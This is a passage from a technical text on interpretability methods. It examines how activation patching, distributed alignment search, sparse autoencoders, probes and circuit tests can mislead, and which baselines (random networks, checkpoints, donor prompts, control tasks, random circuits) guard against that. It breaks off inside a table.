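The ten-branch network from earlier shows why. Suppose its weights are random and the branches contribute 3, −2, 1, −3, 2, −1, 1, −2, 2 and −0.9 to the sum. The sum is 0.1 and the output is 0.2, so T is 0.2. Copying the first branch alone gives an output of 6, a recovery of 3,000%. If the last branch contributed −1.1 instead, T would be −0.2 and the first branch's recovery would be −3,000%.

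A small T does not distort recovery if G shrinks in proportion, as it would if every number in a network's output were a thousand times smaller. But training makes the components' contributions add up towards the right answer, whereas in a random network they largely cancel, so T can be much smaller than the individual effects that make it up. When a researcher averages recovery over many prompts, the few with T closest to zero dominate the average.

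The simplest remedy is to compare raw effects without dividing, which is close to what Vig and colleagues did. However, a trained network has a larger T and therefore tends to have larger effects at every site, including complete cuts. Comparing the shapes of the two curves is more informative, for example by using the share of the total effect found in the middle layers.

Another option is to measure how much closer the patch brings the whole output to that of the clean run. Two different prompts almost always give different outputs, even in a random network, so the denominator is rarely close to zero. However, this measure also counts changes in thousands of tokens irrelevant to the task.

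A researcher can also keep the random layers frozen and train a new output layer to produce the right answers from the final state. If this succeeds, T is no longer near zero, and the layers under study still have random weights. But the output layer will learn to use any useful information in the random states, so the network is no longer strictly a null model. A flexible output layer may also memorise the prompts. The comparison is still unequal if the network remains less accurate than the trained one.

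The second test by Adebayo and colleagues suggests another comparison, with a network trained on shuffled labels. They trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. The networks gave definite answers for the images they had memorised but did no better than guessing on new ones. A transformer trained this way would have a large T on its training examples, although there was no general rule for it to learn. This comparison requires a second training run, which is rarely affordable for a large language model.

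### A pathway that forms during training

An earlier checkpoint of the same network makes an especially good comparison if it already gives the right answers but does not yet have the mechanism. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities and on combinations of two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. Each combined question had three tokens, one each for the person, the first relation (wife) and the second relation (year of birth).

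In one run, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. Its accuracy on these approached 100% only after about fifty times as much training. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

At successive checkpoints, Wang and colleagues replaced one token of a training question with another that changed the answer. They copied one state from the run on the altered question into the run on the original and counted how often the prediction changed. This is noising, so the numbers are not values of G. When grokking began, copying the state after layer 5 at the first relation rarely changed the prediction. The effect then grew smoothly and became strong.

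The architecture stayed the same, so it cannot explain this growth. An increase in accuracy cannot explain it either, because the model answered these training questions correctly throughout. T was therefore never near zero, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of random copies.

The effect of patching the first relation's token must disappear by the last layer. If copying the state there after layer 5 has little effect, the last token must already contain most of the information the model needs about the first relation; if the effect is strong, later layers still depend on the earlier token. Training thus made this information reach the last token later in the network.

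Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the model first memorised the answer to each combined question, then switched to looking up the first fact in the lower layers and using the result to look up the second in the upper layers. The state after layer 5 represented the intermediate entity, "Michelle" in the example, at every checkpoint they examined. So the information was there before the later layers made much use of it, and a probe alone would probably have missed the change.

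Checkpoints from one training run cannot serve as the *B* copies in the formula for p, because they are successive versions of the same network, not independent draws. The method also requires a period in training when the model answers correctly but the mechanism is still weak. A small model trained for a very long time on artificial facts had such a period, but a large language model may not have one for every task.

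### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks have also cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for identifying what a network has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to express each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often ask a language model to describe what a feature responds to, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. They have commonly treated high scores as a sign that the features are meaningful.

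*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and earlier studies had found clear differences in single-layer transformers and those trained on chess.

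Heap and colleagues included a control in which every token received fresh random noise in place of its usual vector, so the same word had a different vector each time. This control scored near chance, so a high score does require a consistent relation between words and internal states. However, a random network also has such a relation. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, a feature can respond to that word alone, which makes the feature very easy to describe.

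Heap and colleagues separated the networks better with a different statistic, which measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way. The earlier match therefore reflected a limitation of the score and was not evidence that the two kinds of network had the same features.

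The results also depended on how the weights were randomised. On several measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's starting weights did. The size of the weights may matter here, since it affects how the residual stream grows from layer to layer.

Heap and colleagues also encountered a problem similar to the one T has. Researchers often measure how much of a model's predictive performance remains when they replace its states with the autoencoder's reconstructions. A random model predicts text very badly with either set of states, so it has no performance to preserve, and they consider the measure meaningful only for the trained model.

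In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In an experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore score highly when the language model has learned nothing, and also when much of the autoencoder is random.

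### What a match with random copies means

One reply to such results is that a random network does compute something. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the randomly initialized layers of a transformer and trained only the embedding layers, which determine how tokens enter and leave the network. These transformers learned to add decimal numbers, do modular arithmetic, balance parentheses, recall associations and reproduce some aspects of ordinary text. Training changed only how the input and output were encoded, so the random layers must already have been able to carry out the necessary steps. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that their autoencoders may have correctly described a simple computation in the random models.

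A trained network can therefore match its randomised copies for two reasons. At a complete cut, the wiring guarantees the match. Elsewhere, the trained and random networks may be doing something similar. Zhong and Andreas's transformers could help to distinguish these cases. If one of them solved a task and had the same spike as a fully trained model, the spike would not require trained layers, but it could still depend on a real computation by layers that happened to have suitable weights.

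A match in either case does not show that the trained network has no mechanism at the site. TabPFN-2.5 had learned to multiply two features, even though its recovery at every layer would match that of random copies. A match at a partial cut can also result from a noisy comparison. If recovery in the random copies ranges from −3,000% to 3,000%, a trained network with a recovery of 80% will not stand out, even if that recovery depends entirely on training. Adding more copies makes p more precise but does not narrow that range.

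If the trained network differs from the copies, training changed the statistic, but the claimed mechanism may not be why. Almost any trained network differs from a random one in some respect, including the size of its weights and its general knowledge of language. A null model used to test a claim about a particular mechanism should share as many of these general properties with the trained network as possible, as the early checkpoints used by Wang and colleagues did.

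Comparing the trained network with random copies also cannot show when the architecture causes training to produce a pattern. For example, the test would count the dispensability of late layers in Pre-LN transformers as learned and miss the role of the normalization.

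## Learned subspaces and the effects their training adds

Copying a whole state copies everything in it, and the architecture guarantees 100% recovery at the readout, so the result cannot show whether the state represents any one thing separately. Researchers test for this by copying only part of a state. If replacing one part changes the city in a model's answer but not its language, that part may be the model's representation of the city.

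The part of a model that represents something is rarely a single neuron, since many neurons contribute to several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for a direction. A state of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a model can represent something by how far that point lies along a direction that combines all 768 numbers. Several perpendicular directions span a subspace. There are infinitely many subspaces, so researchers usually use training to find one, and that training can add effects of its own.

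### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a search of this kind called distributed alignment search, or DAS. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using and picks one of its intermediate variables.
2. The researcher chooses a site and the number of dimensions, *k*, that the variable might occupy there.
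3. The network runs on a donor input and a receiving input. A rotation expresses both states in new coordinates, and the donor's first *k* coordinates replace the receiving state's. The reverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary state, and the network finishes its run.
4. The algorithm runs on the same two inputs, with the chosen variable taking its value from the donor.
5. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

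Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which the two answers match.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It answers "true" if its output is positive:

h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

Suppose the receiving input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the donor is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. An algorithm that takes *p* from the donor has two true inputs and returns "true". But copying h₁ from the donor gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network returns "false". This happens because the hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so the neuron h₁ mixes *p* and *q*. Rotating the hidden state back gives coordinates equal to *p* and *q*. Copying the first coordinate from the donor gives an output of 0.08, so the network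 returns "true".

In a larger test, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received two pairs of objects and had to classify whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces in the first layer for whether each pair was equal, with an IIA of 100%. Groups of whole neurons reached at most 73%, and guessing gives 50%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than guessing.

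Even with an IIA of 100%, a subspace may not represent the variable it seems to. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second. A second search within that subspace isolated the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace stored the two words and may not have represented their relation at all. The same check on the equality network gave about 51%, which suggests its subspace did represent the relation.

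### When the map can be any function

A rotation is a restrictive way of redrawing coordinates. The procedure would also work with any other function that can run in reverse, including one that bends the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on this function, which they call the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

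- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on two facts: only countably many patched states can arise, and uncountably many states lead to any given answer. An unrestricted map can therefore send each combination of copied values to a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

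The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments gave similar results for them. For the task with two pairs of objects, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% IIA in untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using an algorithm that finds the repeated name and answers with the other. IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These untrained models could not do the task, so the alignment map, a neural network trained on a million patched examples, must have supplied much of the behaviour.

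For names that were not in the map's training data, the alignment failed in the random 410-million-parameter model but remained perfect in the trained one.

Restricting the map to rotations, as DAS does, also separated the two. IIA rose along with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to follow one of two algorithms, "(A and B) or (B and C)" or "B and (A or C)", which give the same answers by different steps. With rotations, IIA was about 100% for the algorithm a network had been trained on. For the other algorithm, it was about 75% in a network trained on the first and 65% in a network trained on the second. With a nonlinear map, the gap between the right and wrong algorithms almost vanished in both networks.

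These results support using linear maps, but only for variables that the network represents linearly. If the network represents a variable along a curve, a rotation can miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Linear maps can add an effect too. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes gave an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a single learned direction can move the output further than the whole state that contains it.

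Write Δ for the clean state minus the corrupted state, and *w* for the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure rises as the state moves in each direction. Copying only the part along a direction *d*, a vector of length 1, moves the state by (*d* · Δ)*d*. To first order, which means treating the output as a straight-line function of the state, the effects are:

one direction: (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

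whole state: *w* · Δ

The separate effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the combined effect of the other directions opposes it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). The input changes only the first coordinate, but the output would respond equally to either. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and *w*:

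| Part copied | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction gains its extra effect by moving the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate back. Nothing in the network in this example counteracts the change, and the negative effect comes from how the search divided the state. In the invented network with ten branches, by contrast, five branches alone recovered 220% because three others did lower the sum.

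At the readout, where copying the whole state gives exactly T, the angle θ between the average change in the state and the gradient predicts how large the effect of one direction can be. If the gradient points the same way for every prompt, then to first order:

largest effect / T = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At an angle of 45°, the formula gives 1.207, the value in the example. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, which gives about 3.3.

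### Changing only the training objective

Whether a search gets near that maximum depends on its training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the donor's answer, so a larger effect always lowers the loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout of fourteen models. Some direction could exceed T in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models.

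They then started from the same initial directions but used a loss that penalised effects both above and below T. The resulting effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The network, the prompts and the site were the same, so the objective accounts for most of the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz built sentence pairs that differed only in whether the noun was singular or plural, and DAS exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. In some other grammar tasks the noun itself also changes, and DAS could exceed T there by isolating the relevant difference from a second one that works against it in the whole state. That explanation doesn't apply to pairs that differ only in number. DAS also exceeded T on the task with John and Mary in all 13 cases with unfamiliar sentence templates, because the shift it uses is common to all the prompts.

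Inside the network, most sites are partial cuts, so a learned subspace's effect should be compared with G at the same site. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb of a movie review after layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T, while the direction DAS found there had an effect of 0.86 T. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed nearly all of the difference, so the learned direction worked mainly by making later layers attend more to the verb. Across six small models, the DAS effect significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training towards G brought the effect close to G, whereas training towards T left it too high at most sites.

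Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that patching a single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%. They patched it at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the same code and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The published score is higher than patching the whole state can produce, but the interval includes 100%, so the excess may be chance.

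The evidence from CausalGym is stronger. In its published results, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole state, depending on model size. The mix-up of token positions in CausalGym's code does not explain this, because on the ten tasks the mix-up did not affect, DAS beat copying the whole state in all 90 combinations of task and model size. The other methods did so in only 76 of 600. Most of these methods choose a direction from the states alone, without regard to the effect of patching it. DAS's lead in the ranking is therefore poor evidence that it locates grammatical features better.

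### Dormant pathways

If the gradient in the two-dimensional example were (0, 1), copying the whole state would have no effect, because the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes would still have an effect of 0.5.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. The learned direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the prompts. Neither part affects the output when patched alone, but patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the disconnected part to move the activation along the dormant part, which changes the output.

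Their smallest example is a network that returns its input *x* unchanged, by way of three hidden numbers:

hidden state = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

All the information travels through h₃. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives the same output as copying h₃, even though the network never uses h₂.

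Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They swapped the order in which the names John and Mary first appear in sentences, and used DAS to learn a direction representing that order at the last token in layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% eliminates the average preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

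| Part copied | Feed-forward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction had a substantial effect even though copying all the activations slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. These tests used new names, objects, places and templates, so memorised examples cannot explain the result.

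The architecture helps to make such directions available. The feed-forward part has 3,072 internal activations at each position, and its last step reduces them to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal activations therefore have no effect on the output, whatever the weights. Every dimension of the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component, so for the last column Makelov and colleagues removed only the part of the direction that cannot affect the heads that copy the name. The direction kept most of its effect and was close to the direction those heads respond to most strongly (a cosine similarity of 0.78). They conclude that this direction is largely faithful to the model's computation, even though patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

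The illusion may also explain why editing a feed-forward layer can change a fact even where causal tracing gives no sign that the layer stores it, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in a feed-forward layer is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of its weights. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success would not show where the model had stored the fact.

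Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation in a 2024 reply. Tanyel and Ayvaz write that Wu and colleagues would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues point out that one can describe the same layer as having two subspaces that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. In their three-number network, the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, because rotating the hidden state swaps the roles of the directions. They find cancellation implausible in real models, since nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

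The disagreement is partly about what a successful patch should establish. A dormant pathway is a real property of the weights, and it matters to anyone studying how an intervention could change the model. But it is misleading as an explanation of how the model answers ordinary prompts.

### Two reference measurements

The effect of copying the whole state at the same site is the first measurement to report beside a learned effect. Copying involves no training, so no training objective can have inflated its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend dividing the learned effect by the whole-state effect and attributing any excess to the choice of direction. If the whole state has no effect but the learned direction does, they advise against concluding that the network uses the site. This comparison raises doubts about the direction in GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layer, where the effect was −8% for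 the whole state and 46.7% for the learned direction.

The comparison should use the logit difference where possible, because accuracy cannot rise once copying the whole state gives the right answer on every prompt. Accuracy then cannot show whether another patch has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

A learned direction can have an effect of the right size and still be the wrong direction. In the three-number network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. A search trained to match G will find a direction that matches it by design, so the match is not evidence that the direction represents the variable.

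The comparison also needs a test in which the donor's own answer is the right one. In the network for *p* and *q*, suppose instead that the donor is *p* = 1, *q* = 0 and the receiving input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1. Taking only *p* from the donor should give "true", but copying the whole state gives the donor's answer, "false". A learned part should do better than the whole state in this case, and that doesn't mean its effect is inflated.

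Running the same search on a randomised network gives a baseline for such tests by measuring how well the search can do without any trained mechanism. The map, the amount of training data and the separation between training and test names should match the original experiment. IIA suits this comparison better than recovery because T is close to zero in a randomised network.

Geiger and colleagues ran this check on the task with two pairs of objects. In small random networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The rise means that even a rotation can find something usable if it has enough random directions to choose from, so Geiger and colleagues are too reassuring when they take the result as a sign that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure.

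A fully random network may not reveal a dormant pathway, because the pathway can depend on trained later layers that respond to the dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues also randomised the weights of the feed-forward layer and left the rest of GPT-2 Small unchanged. The search then found a direction in the randomised layer with an even stronger effect than before.

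## Controls inside the trained network: donors, tasks and random components

Randomising the weights removes the claimed mechanism, but it also removes the network's ability to do the task, so the trained and randomised networks differ in more than the mechanism. Other controls keep the trained weights and change the donor prompt, the task or the set of components. Because the architecture also stays the same, these controls are informative only where the architecture alone and the claimed mechanism predict different results.

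### Choosing the donor prompt

In the experiment with the two landmarks, the researcher checks whether the model switches to the donor's answer. The model will switch whether the site holds an intermediate value that later layers use or only the finished answer. A different donor can distinguish these cases.

Suppose a model has to compute *a* = *k* + *b*, and the receiving prompt has *k* = 1 and *b* = 4, so the right answer is 5. The table shows what the model would answer after a patch from each of four kinds of donor.

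| Donor | If the site holds *b* | If the site holds the finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt without a sum | No particular answer | The unrelated prompt's next word |
| Same answer, different *b* (*k* = 2, *b* = 3) | 4 | 5 |
| Same *b*, different answer (*k* = 2, *b* = 4) | 5 | 6 |
| Both different (*k* = 2, *b* = 5) | 6 | 7 |

At the readout, the wiring guarantees the results in the last column. At a site the relevant information has not reached, the answer stays 5 for the three donors with a sum. An irrelevant site therefore cannot be distinguished from one that holds the finished answer by using a same-answer donor, or from one that holds *b* by using a donor with the same *b*. The donor that differs in both respects gives a different result in each case, as Variengien and Winsor's stories and questions did. An unrelated donor shows how much damage any foreign state does.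 If it lowers the original answer's logit as much as a matched donor does, the matched donor's effect on that logit is not evidence about *b*.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) applied such controls to Qwen2.5-7B with the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country to answer but never outputs it. Shalev Merin copied the whole state at the city's last token from a prompt about another city, the donor. When the state was copied after layers 4 to 12, a donor city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82–84% of prompts, while a donor city in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99%.

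These two results alone do not show that the site holds the country. Changing the city in the prompt would have the same effects, so a state that held only the city's name would produce both results. Shalev Merin therefore replaced just the 24 dimensions that distinguish 25 countries, after removing the directions that reflect the words in the city's name. This produced the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, compared with 85% when the whole state was replaced. Replacing the name's directions had no effect, and neither did replacing a random subspace of the same size.

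The random subspace is a lenient control, because 24 random dimensions out of several thousand contain very little of the difference between two states. The name's directions are a harder test, but they can't rule out that the site holds the capital instead of the country, because each country has only one capital. A donor prompt about the currency of the same country would help distinguish the two, since it would have the same intermediate value but a different answer.

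Shalev Merin used same-answer donors for arithmetic problems of the form *a* = *k* ± *b*, where *b* is itself the sum or difference of two digits. The model had to give *a* without first writing *b*. For example, the receiving prompt could have *k* = 1 and *b* = 3 + 1, while the donor has *k* = 2 and *b* = 3 + 0. Both answers are 5. If the model computes *b* and carries it forward from its equation, copying the later tokens should give 1 + 3 = 4, which is wrong for both prompts.

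Copying all five tokens between that equation and the token before the answer, after every layer, gave the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Copying the token of the digit that differed gave it in 88–90%, so a patch could produce this answer. The model therefore did not carry *b* by itself past its equation. It could still have carried the finished answer, which this test could not detect because the answer was the same in both prompts. With donors that had the same *k* but a different answer, copying the five tokens gave the donor's answer in about 8% of pairs. Some information that helps determine the answer therefore passes weakly through these tokens, mostly through the equals sign. Neither kind of donor alone could have shown this.

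In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include donors with the same intermediate value as the original prompt but a different answer. They hypothesize that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. In some donors, only the letters differ. If the right option is fourth in both prompts, copying its position should leave the answer unchanged, but copying its letter should change it. Other donors change the position, or both the position and the letters.

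Mueller and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one token and layer at a time. For the letter, the best layer scored 100% in all three models tested. The architecture guarantees this score at the last token after the last layer, because the benchmark uses only questions that the model answers correctly. For the position, the best layer scored 69% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and 95% in Qwen2.5. DAS, a trained search, raised these scores to 96% in Gemma 2, 93% in Llama 3.1 and 96% in Qwen2.5. The gains in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are better evidence of a separate representation than any score for the letter.

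### Late patches that carry the donor's answer

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used donors that differed from the receiving prompt in both the intermediate value and the answer. Each prompt contained a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, followed by a passage in one of them, and asked for the letter of the passage's language. The donor had a passage in another language and a different table. If a patch transfers only the language, the model should look up the donor's language in the receiving prompt's table.

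Mazaheri copied the residual stream at the last twelve tokens of the prompt in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. The score was the share of answers that gave the predicted letter, minus the average share for the two remaining wrong letters, so a patch that only made the model guess would score about zero. Comparing with the unpatched run would have given such a patch 25 points, and that mistake had produced six false positives in one of Mazaheri's earlier runs. The ranges below cover three random pairings of donors with receiving prompts.

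| Layer patched | Excess of the predicted letter (percentage points) | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | −2 to −1 | 91–93% |
| 36 | 7 to 11 | 81% |
| 39 | 30 to 40 | 55% |
| 42 | 32 to 38 | 53% |
| 45 | 23 to 34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 14 to 32 | 17–21% |

Mazaheri interprets only the results for layers 36 to 42. In later layers, few original answers survive the patch, and Mazaheri argues that this is because the patch entirely replaces the late computation and brings in the donor's finished answer. Mazaheri also doesn't identify a peak layer, because the order of layers 39, 42 and 45 changes between pairings.

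A perfect transfer of the language would leave no original answers, so a fall in their number is not itself a sign of damage. The other two wrong letters are a better sign. Judging from the figures, they made up about 5% of answers at layer 39 but roughly a third or more from layer 48 on, so late patches did disrupt the calculation.

The evidence that late patches copied a finished answer is strong only for the deepest layer. In a smaller run of 60 pairs, the predicted letter happened to match the donor's own answer in eight. According to counts derived from Mazaheri's percentages, a patch at layer 57 produced the predicted letter in seven of these eight pairs but only 15 of the other 52, close to the quarter expected from guessing. A patch at layer 48 produced it in four of the eight and 25 of the 52, about half of each group, so there is no sign of copying at that layer.

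In a second model, Gemma 4 31B, the excess rose to 55–65 points in late layers, while the model kept only 9–15% of its original answers. This result fits a successful transfer of the language better than wholesale copying, though Mazaheri treats it as the largest sign of such copying. The predicted letter comes from the receiving prompt's table and is seldom the donor's answer, so copying the donor's answer would rarely produce it.

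The results also depend on which prompts are paired. Mazaheri tested 42 sites, including single heads, under four random pairings in a second task, where the model tracked objects as they changed places. The effect was significant at 21, 19, 15 and 23 sites, and only 14 sites were significant under all four pairings. Most of the unstable results were for single heads, so a map of heads from one pairing can contain peaks that disappear when the same prompts are paired differently.

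### Changing the task

A control can also keep the prompts and change the task that the model or a probe performs on them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this idea for probes that identify parts of speech. Its control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

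The next table gives their results, in percent, for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The control changes which layer looks best. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity, perhaps because a probe can recognise individual words more easily in layer 1.

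The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But the model may not use the property at that site. In Shalev Merin's questions about capitals, a simple readout at the last token correctly identified the country in 92–100% of cases from layer 12 on, yet replacing the whole state at that token had almost no effect up to layer 20.

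The control for ordinary patching is to run the same patch on a different task, rather than to use random labels, because there is no probe that could memorise them. If the prompts have the same length and differ at the same tokens, the architecture fixes the same values at both ends of the heat map for every task. A site that peaks for every task is therefore a shared route, while a site that peaks for only one may be part of that task's mechanism. A shared route may still be learned, since training can produce attention heads that move many kinds of information.

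Mazaheri's study makes such a comparison, using the same passages and tables but a different task. The task was to determine whether the passage contained a question mark, which does not require knowing its language. The donor's language should not affect the answer, so Mazaheri could not use the answer as the measure and instead estimated, from the residual stream a few layers after the patch, how strongly the model favoured naming the donor's language.

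Patching layer 39 moved this estimate 30.3 times as far as patching the most effective site before the middle layers when the task needed the language (95% interval 18.6 to 53.4), and 4.2 times as far when it did not (2.9 to 6.6). So some information about the language reaches this depth regardless of the task, but the high peak depends on whether the task needs it.

However, the estimate is a poor guide to the effect on the answer. At layer 39, copying only the attention output moved the estimate almost as far as copying the whole residual stream. But in 80 pairs, copying the attention output switched the answer to the predicted letter once, while copying the residual stream switched it 29 times. A task comparison based on such an estimate shows where information arrives but gives little evidence of where the model uses it.

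*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The paper used two control tasks to address this. The first gave all states at the same position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position could help predict them.

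All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gain in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Position alone therefore does not explain which patches succeed.

Different results for two tasks also do not show that the model uses two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied only how common the tokens were in a single task, copying a repeated sequence. An automated search returned visibly different circuits for common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. But connections found only for one group of tokens generally worked for the others too, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Before concluding that two tasks use different mechanisms, researchers should therefore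 also check that a candidate mechanism for one task fails on the other.

### Random circuits of equal size

A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. To test one, researchers keep its connections and replace what passes along all the others with values from a corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full model's. But a large enough set of connections may keep the output close regardless of which connections it contains, so a faithfulness score needs a baseline.

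Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared four published circuits with random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two were from GPT-2 Small, one for completing the sentence about John and Mary and one for completing a range of years with a later year. The other two were from smaller models, one for continuing a repeated sequence and one for naming the next variable in a description of computer code. For each test, they drew 100 random circuits to assess whether the published one would beat more than 90% of such circuits. To pass at their significance level of 0.05, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100.

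The second row of the table below compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing an equally large random circuit made of other connections. In the third row, the random circuit could come from anywhere in the model.

| Test | John and Mary | Later year | Repeated sequence | Code description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful than random circuits containing this share of the model | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
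| More damaging to remove than other connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
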